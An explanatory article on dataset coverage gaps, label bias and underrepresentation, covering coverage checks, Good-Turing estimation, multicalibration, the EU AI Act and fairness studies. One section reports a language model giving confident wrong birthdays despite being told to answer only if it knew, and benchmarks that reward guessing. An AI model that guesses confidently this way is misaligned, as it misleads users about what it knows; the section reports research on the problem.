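When a dataset records everyone's attributes, a program can search it for gaps in coverage. Shahbazi, Erfanian and Asudeh, in *Coverage-based Data-centric Approaches for Responsible and Trustworthy AI*, call a group uncovered if the dataset has fewer than a chosen number of its members. A dataset with too few older women also has too few older women with dark skin, so the program needs to report only the broadest uncovered groups. Even this shorter list can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so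 no algorithm can guarantee to complete it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). A laptop could still check every combination of FHIBE's four attributes in moments.

### Confirming that a group is missing

Scraped images rarely come with the attributes of the people in them, so someone has to look through the images to find members of a group. If a group needs 100 members to count as covered, checkers can stop once they have found 100. But if they have found only 60, another 40 could be among the images they haven't seen, so they may have to look at the whole dataset before they can say that the group is uncovered.

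Software is a poor substitute when the group is rare. Shahbazi and colleagues report a test of face classifiers on 3,000 photographs, only 20 of them of women. One classifier got 96.5% of the photographs right, yet only 8% of the faces it labelled female belonged to women. These figures imply that it labelled about 100 faces female, five times the true number, and that about 92 of them belonged to men. With 2,980 men in the set, even a small error rate can easily mislabel more men as female than there are women. An auditor who relied on this count might have decided that the dataset covered women when it did not.

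Shahbazi and colleagues propose a method that saves human checkers a great deal of work. A checker looks at a set of images and says whether anybody in it belongs to a given group. A "no" rules out the entire set. After a "yes", the program splits the set in two and the checker looks again. The process can stop once 100 separate sets have each produced a "yes". But with sets of 50 images, confirming that a group is completely absent from LAION-5B would still take about 117 million questions.

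### Missing a rare group by chance

As in the festival-costume example, a random sample of $N$ people has a probability of about $e^{-Np}$ of missing a group that makes up a share $p$ of the population. For a group of one in a million and a sample of a million, that is about 37%, so if there were 1,000 separate groups of this size, the sample would miss about 368 of them. Larger random samples soon overcome this problem. In a random sample of ten million, each group is absent with probability $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000, and the chance of missing any of the thousand groups is below 5%. A random sample of 1.2 billion would almost certainly include at least 1,000 members of each group.

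So chance alone is not a good reason to reject very large datasets. It rules out complete certainty, but a builder can make the probability of missing a group as small as they like by drawing more people. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of selection, which isn't true of a web crawl.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Good-Turing estimation uses the number of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on work by the mathematician Alan Turing.

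Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 voice recordings at random from an archive and notes the language of each. Sixty of the recordings are in languages that occur only once in the sample. The researcher can estimate that 6% (60/1,000) of the recordings in the archive are in languages missing from the sample.

To see why, take one recording out of the sample. Its language is new to the other 999 only if it occurs exactly once in the full sample, which is true of 60 of the 1,000 recordings. The next random recording should therefore bring in a new language about 6% of the time. In symbols, if language $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the archive, the expected fraction of a sample of $N$ recordings whose language occurs once is

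$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1},$$

which is also the expected share of the archive in languages that $N-1$ random draws have missed.

The estimate doesn't show which languages are missing or how many, so the 6% could be ten languages or several hundred. It also applies only to the archive, so it leaves out any language that nobody has recorded.

Duplicates are another problem with web data. If the only clip in some language appears three times in a crawl, the language no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate of what is missing falls even though the crawl has collected nothing new.

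### The same count sets a floor on a language model's mistakes

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to facts about people. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that isn't in its training data. Albert Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, but a less famous person's may appear only once, for example in an obituary.

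Their result concerns base models, which have only learned to imitate their training text. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, each a question with its answer. The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

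Here $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. For answers to which the model gives high probability, it is the difference between how often they occur in the model's own output and in the text it is imitating. Ordinary training tends to make $\delta$ small.

Suppose 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons. The second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 points, so a model with $\delta=0$ gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts 90 points, so the bound is useless.

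Good-Turing estimation explains the main term, because the singleton rate estimates how often a question will be about somebody whose birthday isn't in the training data. A model that imitates the text will still give a date, and a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so the bound can't be improved much. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already linked facts seen once to errors, but its analysis didn't include questions or the option of declining to answer.

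The proof assumes that the training data contains no false statements, so correcting labels would not remove these errors, which affect people about whom little has been written. But a model can avoid them by answering "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. They blame the errors' persistence partly on testing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guessed would score higher than one that declined to answer.

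### A missing group may leave no trace

Suppose two worlds differ only in that the second also contains a mountain village whose people have never appeared online. A web crawler would collect the same dataset in both, so any test that examines only the dataset must give the same result in both. A test that correctly shows every group is covered in the first world would therefore be wrong in the second.

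No dataset can guarantee that every group is covered. A larger crawl or a better test doesn't change this, because the missing information was never in the data and someone has to bring it in from outside.

Survey designers usually start with such information. According to Shahbazi and colleagues, the designers identify the groups in the population and then seek enough people from each, though they can't control who replies. Many machine-learning teams instead work with "found data" and have little say in how others collected it.

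Complete lists exist for some populations. A parliament publishes the names of its members and a hospital keeps records of its patients, so a builder could check that a dataset covers either group. A builder can't guarantee coverage for a web crawl, because it has no stated population and because the relevant traits include many that official records omit. Censuses don't record hairstyles, for example, but Xiang and colleagues found that hairstyles affect how well software matches faces.

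### Cases that destroy their own record

Even a complete list doesn't help if the events on it can't be recorded. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people at nine organisations about their problems working with AI data. One of them managed a product that analyses data from vehicle fleets. The most severe crashes destroy the equipment that records the data, so a team could study 10,000 crashes, this person said, and still be missing the most important 10%, which account for 95% of the fatal accidents.

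On those figures, the records contain 90% of all crashes but only 5% of the fatal ones. The share of recorded crashes that are fatal is $0.05/0.90$, or one-eighteenth, of the true share. Doubling the number of vehicles would double the records without reducing that error. This is an extreme form of selection bias, because a crash's severity determines whether its data survives.

The numbers come from one person's account and may be rough. The limit is also specific to this recorder. A tougher device would survive more crashes, and police reports or an inspection of the wreck could supply some of the missing facts. A dataset builder can often use another method to reach cases that seem unrecordable, but first has to know that they are missing.

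Some gaps should stay. If people refuse to be photographed, a builder who respects their refusal can't also promise to include them.

### What deliberate collection would cost

Sony paid $10.75 for each image it bought for FHIBE but kept only a little over a third of them, so each image it kept cost about $30. At that rate, a billion usable images would cost about $30 billion before fixed costs.

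But covering a fixed list of groups takes far fewer than a billion images. Collecting 1,000 images for each of FHIBE's 3,600 possible groups would take 3.6 million images and cost about $108 million, which a large company could afford. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that members of rare groups cost no more to find than anyone else and that every group has enough willing members. Ten more yes-or-no attributes would raise the cost to about $110 billion. Cost therefore limits how finely a builder can divide people into groups, but it doesn't prevent covering a reasonable list.

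### Minimum numbers for named groups

A builder can make a narrower guarantee that the dataset will include a minimum number of examples for each named group above a stated size. The direct method is targeted sampling, in which the builder looks for members of each group until there are enough. The builder must be able to name the groups, find their members, get their agreement and confirm that they belong.

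The choice of source greatly affects how many records a builder must draw to cover a group. Finding 1,000 members of a group takes about 100,000 random draws if the group is 1% of the source, but only about 5,000 if it is 20%. Shahbazi and colleagues describe programs that choose between sources automatically. A user might ask for 1,000 breast cancer records from Chicago, at least 20% of them from Black patients. The program decides which database to draw from next and discards records from groups that already have enough. When there are only two groups and every source costs the same, the best choice is the source most likely to supply the rarer group.

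If the builder samples at random within each group, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a tolerance as well. Suppose a developer wants to measure a model's error rate in $K$ groups. To be at least 95% sure that every measured rate is within 5 percentage points of the true one, it is enough to test

$$n=\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2\times0.05^2}$$

people from each group. One group needs 738 people. With 3,600 groups, each needs 2,376, or about 8.6 million people in all. The number per group only roughly triples because it depends on the logarithm of the number of groups.

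Safety engineers make a similar promise about covering situations. Gopinath and colleagues found that practitioners judged a dataset by whether it covered the situations in which a system must behave safely. Someone has to list those situations, and the guarantee doesn't cover any they fail to think of.

### Accurate predictions for many groups at once

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, a guarantee about the predictions of models that predict a probability, such as the chance that somebody will repay a loan. A model is calibrated if, of the people it gives a 30% chance, about 30% repay.

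Calibration for a whole group can hide unfair treatment within it. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from a poor district. Of these, 200 have steady jobs and a 70% chance of repaying, while the other 800 have a 20% chance. A model that gives everyone the average, 30%, is perfectly calibrated for the district, but the 200 applicants with steady jobs may lose loans they would probably have repaid.

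Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a long list, including overlapping groups such as "people in this district with steady jobs". Write $x_i$ for the prediction for person $i$, and $p_i^*$ for that person's true probability given the available information. For every group $S$ on the list and every predicted value $v$, the average of $p_i^*$ among members of $S$ with $x_i=v$ must be within a tolerance $\alpha$ of $v$:

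$$\left|\,v-\mathbb{E}\left[p_i^*\mid i\in S,\ x_i=v\right]\right|\le\alpha.$$

(The full definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.)

The training method looks for a group and a predicted value that break this rule, shifts those predictions to the observed average, and repeats. In the example, applicants with steady jobs have a prediction of 30% but repay 70% of the time, so the method first raises their prediction to 70%. The remaining applicants in the district still have a prediction of 30% but repay only 20% of the time, so it then lowers theirs to 20%.

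| | Steady job (200 people) | Others (800 people) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 30% | 30% | 0.040 |
| After the first correction | 70% | 30% | 0.008 |
| After the second correction | 70% | 20% | 0 |

Each correction brings the predictions closer to the truth, so the process must end. In practice, because the method estimates the averages from a sample, it stops when the remaining errors are within the tolerance.

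The guarantee has conditions. The developer must fix the list of groups in advance, and it must be possible to tell from the recorded data whether somebody belongs to each one. Every group must make up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. The training examples must be a random sample of that population, with correct outcomes. The number of examples that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove to be sufficient grows in proportion to

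$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}.$$

With 30 recorded yes-or-no attributes, there are 438,480 groups defined by exactly four of them. Protecting all of those that are large enough takes only about 1.6 times as many examples as protecting 3,600 groups. But if the smallest group is a hundred times rarer, the number of examples needed grows a thousandfold. Rarity therefore increases the need for data much more than the number of groups does, although computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

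Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that a developer can add multicalibration to an existing model with little loss of accuracy, and that any large change it makes to the predictions is an improvement. They note that multicalibration doesn't repair unfair data. If a bank's clerks had falsely recorded one community's payments as missed, the model would learn those false rates. If the bank had recorded only applicants' districts, the model couldn't pick out those with steady jobs.

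Multicalibration also doesn't make error rates equal across groups. Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is rare in most populations but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. An accurate test would predict higher risks for that population and might also produce more false alarms there. Multicalibration would require the developer to look for differences within the population too, so that predictions didn't rest on ancestry alone. Someone who thinks equal error rates matter more would want a different guarantee. Multicalibration applies to predicted probabilities, so it doesn't control whom an image generator draws when a user asks for a doctor.

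### What European law requires

The European Union first proposed a legal standard close to the strict promise, then weakened it. The first draft of the AI Act, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), required data for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be "free of errors and complete". In June 2023 the European Parliament preferred data that was "appropriately vetted for errors", according to the law firm Baker Botts.

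The Act as adopted in 2024 restored the original phrase with a qualification. Article 10(3) requires datasets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and gaps. Recital 67, in the Act's preamble, applies the same standard to labels. The article also requires suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and it lets a provider combine datasets to meet the standard. A provider must therefore name a purpose and a population, which the builder of a web crawl seldom does. The plain-language summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits the qualification and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors", though the page notes that its summaries aren't legally binding.

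The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It left the wording of Article 10(3) unchanged but postponed its application. Systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses must comply from 2 December 2027, and those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

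The amendment also affects how developers can check coverage. Counting groups defined by ethnicity or health requires data on those traits, which European privacy law protects especially strictly. The original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may use the data only if no alternative, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission doesn't require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

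The Act sets no minimum group size or error tolerance for "sufficiently representative". Technical standards could supply such numbers, but they are late, and the European Union cites that delay as one reason for amending the Act.

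## Do wrong labels or missing people distort a model more?

The AI Act requires data to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, but a developer with a limited budget may have to choose between looking for missing people and checking existing labels. Wrong labels scattered at random usually do little harm, but those concentrated in one group can do a great deal, sometimes more than leaving the whole group out. Leaving people out does the most harm when they differ from everyone else in ways that matter for the prediction.

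### How wrong labels move the decision rule

Suppose a model predicts whether patients have a disease, and let $p$ be the true probability that a patient with certain features has it. The model makes the fewest mistakes if it predicts disease whenever $p$ is above one half.

Now suppose that careless annotators flip every label, in either direction, with the same probability $e$. A label then reads "yes" with probability

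$$q=(1-e)p+e(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

As long as the error rate $e$ is below one half, the probability $q$ of a positive recorded label is above one half exactly when the true probability $p$ is. A model that learns these probabilities well therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers as one trained on correct labels. With 20% of labels flipped, a patient whose true probability is 60% appears to have a probability of 56%. Because this is closer to 50%, the model needs roughly 2.8 times as many examples to detect the difference, but a large dataset can compensate for errors of this kind.

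Label bias is different. Suppose annotators miss a fraction $f$ of the true cases in one group and make no other mistakes. A label in that group reads "yes" with probability $(1-f)p$, which is above one half only if

$$p>\frac{1}{2(1-f)}.$$

If $f$ is 20%, a member of the group needs a true probability above 62.5% to get a "yes", while everyone else needs one above 50%. More data doesn't help, because the model is learning the biased labels correctly.

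The effect of missing people depends on who is missing. If members of a group go missing regardless of their labels, the proportion of "yes" labels among those who remain is still $p$, and the rule doesn't change. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses the case in which each group member labelled "yes" stays in the dataset with probability $\beta$ and nobody else goes missing. The proportion of "yes" labels in the group then becomes $\beta p/(\beta p+1-p)$, which is above one half only if $p>1/(1+\beta)$.

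| What happens to one group's data | True probability a member needs for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| 20% of the group missing at random | 50% |
| 20% of its positive examples missing | 55.6% |
| 20% of its positive labels turned negative | 62.5% |
| Half of its positive examples missing | 66.7% |
| Half of its positive labels turned negative | 100% |

In the last case, the best rule for the biased data rejects the whole group. Missing positives can have the same result. If only a third of the group's positives remain in the data, the rule accepts a member only if their true probability of being positive is above 75%, and in some groups nobody's probability is that high.

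Reweighting can correct for missing positive examples if the developer knows how many are missing. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) removed examples and flipped labels in training data and found that some correction methods, including a form of reweighting, kept their accuracy and fairness stable.

### Eight tests with a group removed or mislabelled

*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two faults most directly. The researchers used seven datasets popular in fairness research, five of tabular records and two of medical images. They ran two tests on one of the tabular datasets, a set of US census records, and one on each of the others, for a total of eight. In each test, they either removed some or all members of a historically disadvantaged group from the training data or flipped some or all of the group's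 positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each training run ten times.

Their main measure is the gap in true positive rates, which is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. A true positive rate is the share of real positive cases that the model finds. A positive label generally marks something that the person benefits from having identified, such as good credit or a disease that needs treatment. The table gives results for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the first column.

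| What the model predicts, and the group affected | No change | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.55* |
| High income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.63* |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Low violent crime, communities not classed as White | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67* |
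| Employment, people not classed as White | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* |
| Disease in chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.48* |
| Tumours in skin images, people with very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.28* |

Removing a whole group significantly widened the gap in two of the eight tests and narrowed it in one. Flipping a fifth of the group's positive labels widened it in four, and flipping all of them widened it in six. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation in training data and that label bias matters more.

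Heavy label bias was clearly worse than removing people in these tests, but mild label bias was much closer. In the first income test, removing women did as much damage as flipping 20% of their positive labels. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, removing women widened the gap more, to 0.30, compared with 0.20 for flipping the labels.

The X-ray result also looks different when the gap is split into its two parts.

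| Training data | Men's cases found | Women's cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 44% |
| All women removed | 45% | 39% |
| 20% of women's positive labels flipped | 49% | 40% |
| All of women's positive labels flipped | 52% | 3% |

The model missed about as many of the women's cases when its training data included no women as when the data included women but had a fifth of their positive labels flipped to negative. The gap between women and men was wider with the flipped labels, mainly because the model happened to find more of the men's cases.

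The "untouched" test data could still contain errors. Software had extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports, and any bias in that step would be in both the training and test data. The experiments measure only the harm from the faults the team added.

### How proxies direct the harm

The models did not receive the attribute that defined each group, such as gender or race, but they could often infer it from proxies, which are features that reveal it. To measure how strong the proxies were, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict each person's group from the other features, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.998 for gender in chest X-rays, but only 0.69 for race in the reoffending data and 0.68 in the employment data.

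The arithmetic of flipped labels explains why this matters. Suppose that a fraction $d$ of the people with certain features belong to the mislabelled group, and that everyone with those features has the same true probability $p$. If the model can't tell the groups apart, the proportion of "yes" labels it learns from is $p(1-df)$, so everyone with those features needs

$$p>\frac{1}{2(1-df)}.$$

When 20% of the group's positive labels are flipped and the group makes up half of these people, the model's rule depends on its proxies as follows.

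| | Mislabelled group needs | Everyone else needs |
|---|---|---|
| Features reveal the group | 62.5% | 50% |
| Features say nothing about the group | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Strong proxies concentrate the harm on the mislabelled group, while weak ones spread it over everyone. In the reoffending test, the harm spread. Flipping all the positive labels of Black defendants left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.15, but made the model nearly useless. It now identified only 22% of the White defendants who did not reoffend, down from 85%, and 7% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, predicted that everyone in both groups would reoffend, so its gap was exactly zero and it would have seemed perfectly fair to a developer who looked only at the gap.

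Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxies from the income data one at a time, and found that flipped labels widened the gap less with each removal. Removing proxies limits the disparity but doesn't correct the labels. It is also easier with tables than with images, because a developer can delete a column but can't easily remove the signs of a patient's sex from an X-ray.

### Is it better to leave a group out than to mislabel it?

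Ceccon and colleagues claim that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to omit the disadvantaged group from training. They base this on comparing models trained without each group to models trained with 20% of that group's positive labels flipped.

In seven of the eight tests, the difference between omission and inclusion was no larger than its standard deviation, so typical variation between training runs could easily reverse it. In the crime test, for example, omission gave a gap 0.11 smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.17. For X-rays and reoffending, the published comparison slightly favours inclusion, although the separate results in the first table above favour omission.

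The one clear exception was the test on unmarried people's incomes, where omission narrowed the gap by 0.13, give or take 0.06. But removing unmarried people had narrowed that gap even when their labels were correct. Only 7% of unmarried people had high incomes, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more often and correctly identifies more of the unmarried people who have them.

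These results therefore don't establish that omission is better than mild label bias, though they do support that conclusion for severe label bias. When the team flipped 80% of the women's positive X-ray labels, the gap was 0.40, compared with 0.06 when it left women out. With the original labels, the gap was 0.01, so correcting the labels would have been better than either.

Ceccon and colleagues urge developers not to use their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend keeping scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing, where it can expose faults caused by wrong labels or missing people.

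### Studies in which missing people mattered

An earlier experiment on the same X-ray collection reached a seemingly different conclusion. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise 14 chest diseases using only men's images, only women's images or a mixture. They kept the number of images constant and gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease, so differences in dataset size or disease frequency could not explain the results.

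Researchers trained models to detect disease in X-rays and measured how often each model ranked a patient with a disease above one without it. Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when 25% of the training images came from the under-represented sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with an equal mix. Models trained on an equal mix did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone, so including women did not measurably reduce performance for men. The researchers found the same pattern with three types of neural network and with a second X-ray collection.

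The two studies are compatible. Ceccon and colleagues also found that removing women reduced the share of women's cases the model detected from 44% to 39%. They called this effect minor because they were comparing it with a drop to 3%, but it might matter to a hospital choosing between two products.

Missing people can matter more when a dataset leaves out whole ways of living. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial services and one research model on household photographs from Dollar Street. Their version of the collection covered 117 kinds of object in 264 homes across 54 countries. A system got a photograph right if annotators in the United States judged that any of its five best guesses matched the object.

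Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. The Microsoft service labelled a photograph of soap in a Nepali home "food, cheese, bread, cake, sandwich", while most of the services at least recognised a sink or bathroom in a photograph of soap in a British home.

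DeVries and colleagues think the systems failed because the same object's appearance and surroundings vary from place to place. A toothbrush, for example, may be in a home with no bathroom. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) later compared photographs feature by feature. Roofs, ceilings and nappies were among the objects that differed most between poor and rich homes. Floors differed mainly in texture, pattern and the angle of the photograph.

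The study of household objects is weaker evidence about causes than the X-ray experiment. DeVries and colleagues mapped where images in three popular datasets came from, and found that Africa, India, China and South-East Asia were badly under-represented. But they didn't retrain the systems on a different mix of images, and commercial services don't publish their training data. The labels were also part of the problem, since Dollar Street classed some pots for keeping food cool as "refrigerators".

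### When a group's absence does no harm

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, offer a formula that covers both results. It divides a model's error on group $g$ into a part that only the group's own examples can reduce, a part that anyone's examples can reduce, and a part that no amount of data removes:

$$\text{error}_g\approx\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,a}}+\frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,b}}+\delta_g.$$

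Here $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group and $n$ is the total. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, $\sigma_g$ is zero and it makes no difference whose examples the dataset contains. If other people's examples don't improve the model's predictions for the group, $\tau_g$ is zero and only the group's own examples help.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, varying both the mix of two groups and the total number of examples. In one, a model classified pictures by whether their subject moves by air or by land, and the groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). A model learns little about birds from pictures of planes, and in the fitted formula each group's error depended almost entirely on its own examples. When the total was fixed and only the mix changed, the overall error rose sharply once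 animals made up less than 10% of the training images. For skin lesions, it rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. In three non-image datasets, including the income data that Ceccon and colleagues also used, the total number of examples mattered more. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact fitted values, because very different values can fit the same results.

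The formula also gives the mix with the lowest average error over a whole population. If $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population, its best share of the dataset is proportional to $(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(a+1)}$. For a minority that makes up 10% of the population, with the same $\sigma$ as the majority and $a=0.5$ (roughly the value fitted for the animals and vehicles), the best share is about 19%. So even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should often give a minority a larger share of the dataset than it has of the population.

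Fitting the formula requires training many models. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quicker check, which compares the lists of numbers a model produces internally for people in the two groups. If people with the same true answer get similar lists whatever their group, examples from one group should be nearly as useful as examples from the other.

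They prove a version of this. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on how differently a model represents the two groups, comparing people with the same true answer. (The measure is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.) If developers then retrain only the model's last layer on two different mixes of the groups,

$$\left|\text{change in a group's accuracy}\right|\le 2\varepsilon+\left|\text{change in overall accuracy}\right|.$$

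In a small experiment, Alloula and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, with some digits in red and others in green. Retraining without red digits hardly affected accuracy on red ones, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd or even. Retraining with too few low digits, or too few high ones, sharply reduced accuracy on the scarce digits. The network's representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits.

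The same held in medical data. A model that detected fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether or not its retraining data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, whereas balancing it by type of procedure or camera angle raised average accuracy by about 3 points.

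Alloula and colleagues also tested some common explanations for why extra examples help some groups more than others. Neither how rare a group was in the original training data nor how badly the model initially performed on it reliably predicted how much extra examples would help. They cite two other medical imaging studies in which accuracy for women stayed the same or sometimes fell as the share of images from women rose.

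In most of these experiments, the model had already trained on a random sample containing both groups, and the team changed only the later data. This is a milder omission than leaving a group out entirely. When the team trained models from scratch, performance was up to ten times as sensitive to the mix, though the internal distance still predicted which groups would suffer. The groups were also broad, so a result for "White" and "non-White" patients can hide a large effect on one ethnic group.

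Leaving people out therefore does little harm when their features predict the outcome in the same way as everyone else's and the dataset includes other people with similar features. It does harm when the same features point to different outcomes, or when the group has features absent from the training data, such as a bar of soap that looks like cheese. But a developer can't tell which case applies without some examples from the missing group.

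### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-known case of label bias outside the laboratory involves a label that accurately recorded something other than what it was used to measure. Health systems in the United States use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and two co-authors examined a widely used algorithm that gives every patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th qualified if their doctors agreed.

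The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. But they spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients have less access to care. If a system spends $10,000 a year on a White patient and $8,000 on an equally ill Black patient, a model that predicts both figures perfectly will give the Black patient a lower score.

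The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who would receive extra help, and correcting the disparity would raise this share to 46.5%.

This could have happened even if nobody had been missing from the data. Adding more Black patients would have given the model more examples of low spending, so it would have estimated the wrong quantity more precisely. Routine checks might also have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have rated cost as a reliable and well-measured label.

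*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the finding rests on one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The exact percentages probably vary between hospitals, but the mechanism operates wherever spending on equally ill patients is unequal and a model predicts that spending.

Recent work on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, shows how better predictions can strengthen this effect. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* compares a new cost model, Franklin, with an existing one, HCC. Franklin was much more accurate for every racial group and placed more Black and Hispanic people among the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted costs.

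| Share of each group in the lowest-cost tenth | HCC | Franklin |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.1% | 15.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.2% | 22.9% |
| White | 9.6% | 8.8% |

The figure for Black patients closely matches the 16.0% who were actually in the lowest-cost tenth. The model is meant to predict cost, so this case differs from the 2019 audit. But if a hospital used such a model to decide who needs help, the more accurate version could well leave out more Black and Hispanic patients.

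### Looking for these faults before training

Ceccon and colleagues propose three measurements that a developer can make without an unbiased test set. The first compares group sizes, the second measures how well a model can guess group membership, and the third looks for label bias by checking whether a model separates positive from negative cases less well in the disadvantaged group. When the team deliberately flipped labels, the third measurement rose in almost every dataset but barely changed in the reoffending data. They concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that accurately records a difference between groups.

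*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a more general tool built by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It looks for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but have nothing to do with the disease. For each recorded attribute, it measures utility (how much the attribute reveals about the label) and detectability (how well software can read the attribute from the image or text itself). A model could exploit any attribute that scores high on both.

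The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic used a different camera and often placed a ruler beside the lesion, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer.

Drenkow and colleagues ran G-AUDIT on a public training set of 25,331 skin images labelled as malignant or benign.

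| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size probably indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. Software could still detect the original size after the team resized every image. In a second dataset, of doctors' notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty was a more likely shortcut than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. An audit of only race and sex would have missed the largest risks in both datasets.

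However, a utility of zero for skin colour means only that skin colour was almost no help in predicting which lesions in the dataset were labelled "malignant". The dataset could still have too few images of dark skin. G-AUDIT can't examine attributes that nobody recorded, and it takes the labels as given, so it couldn't have shown that cost was a poor label for need. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this because patients' records also contained direct signs of illness to compare with the scores.

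## How far do these faults reach the models people use now?

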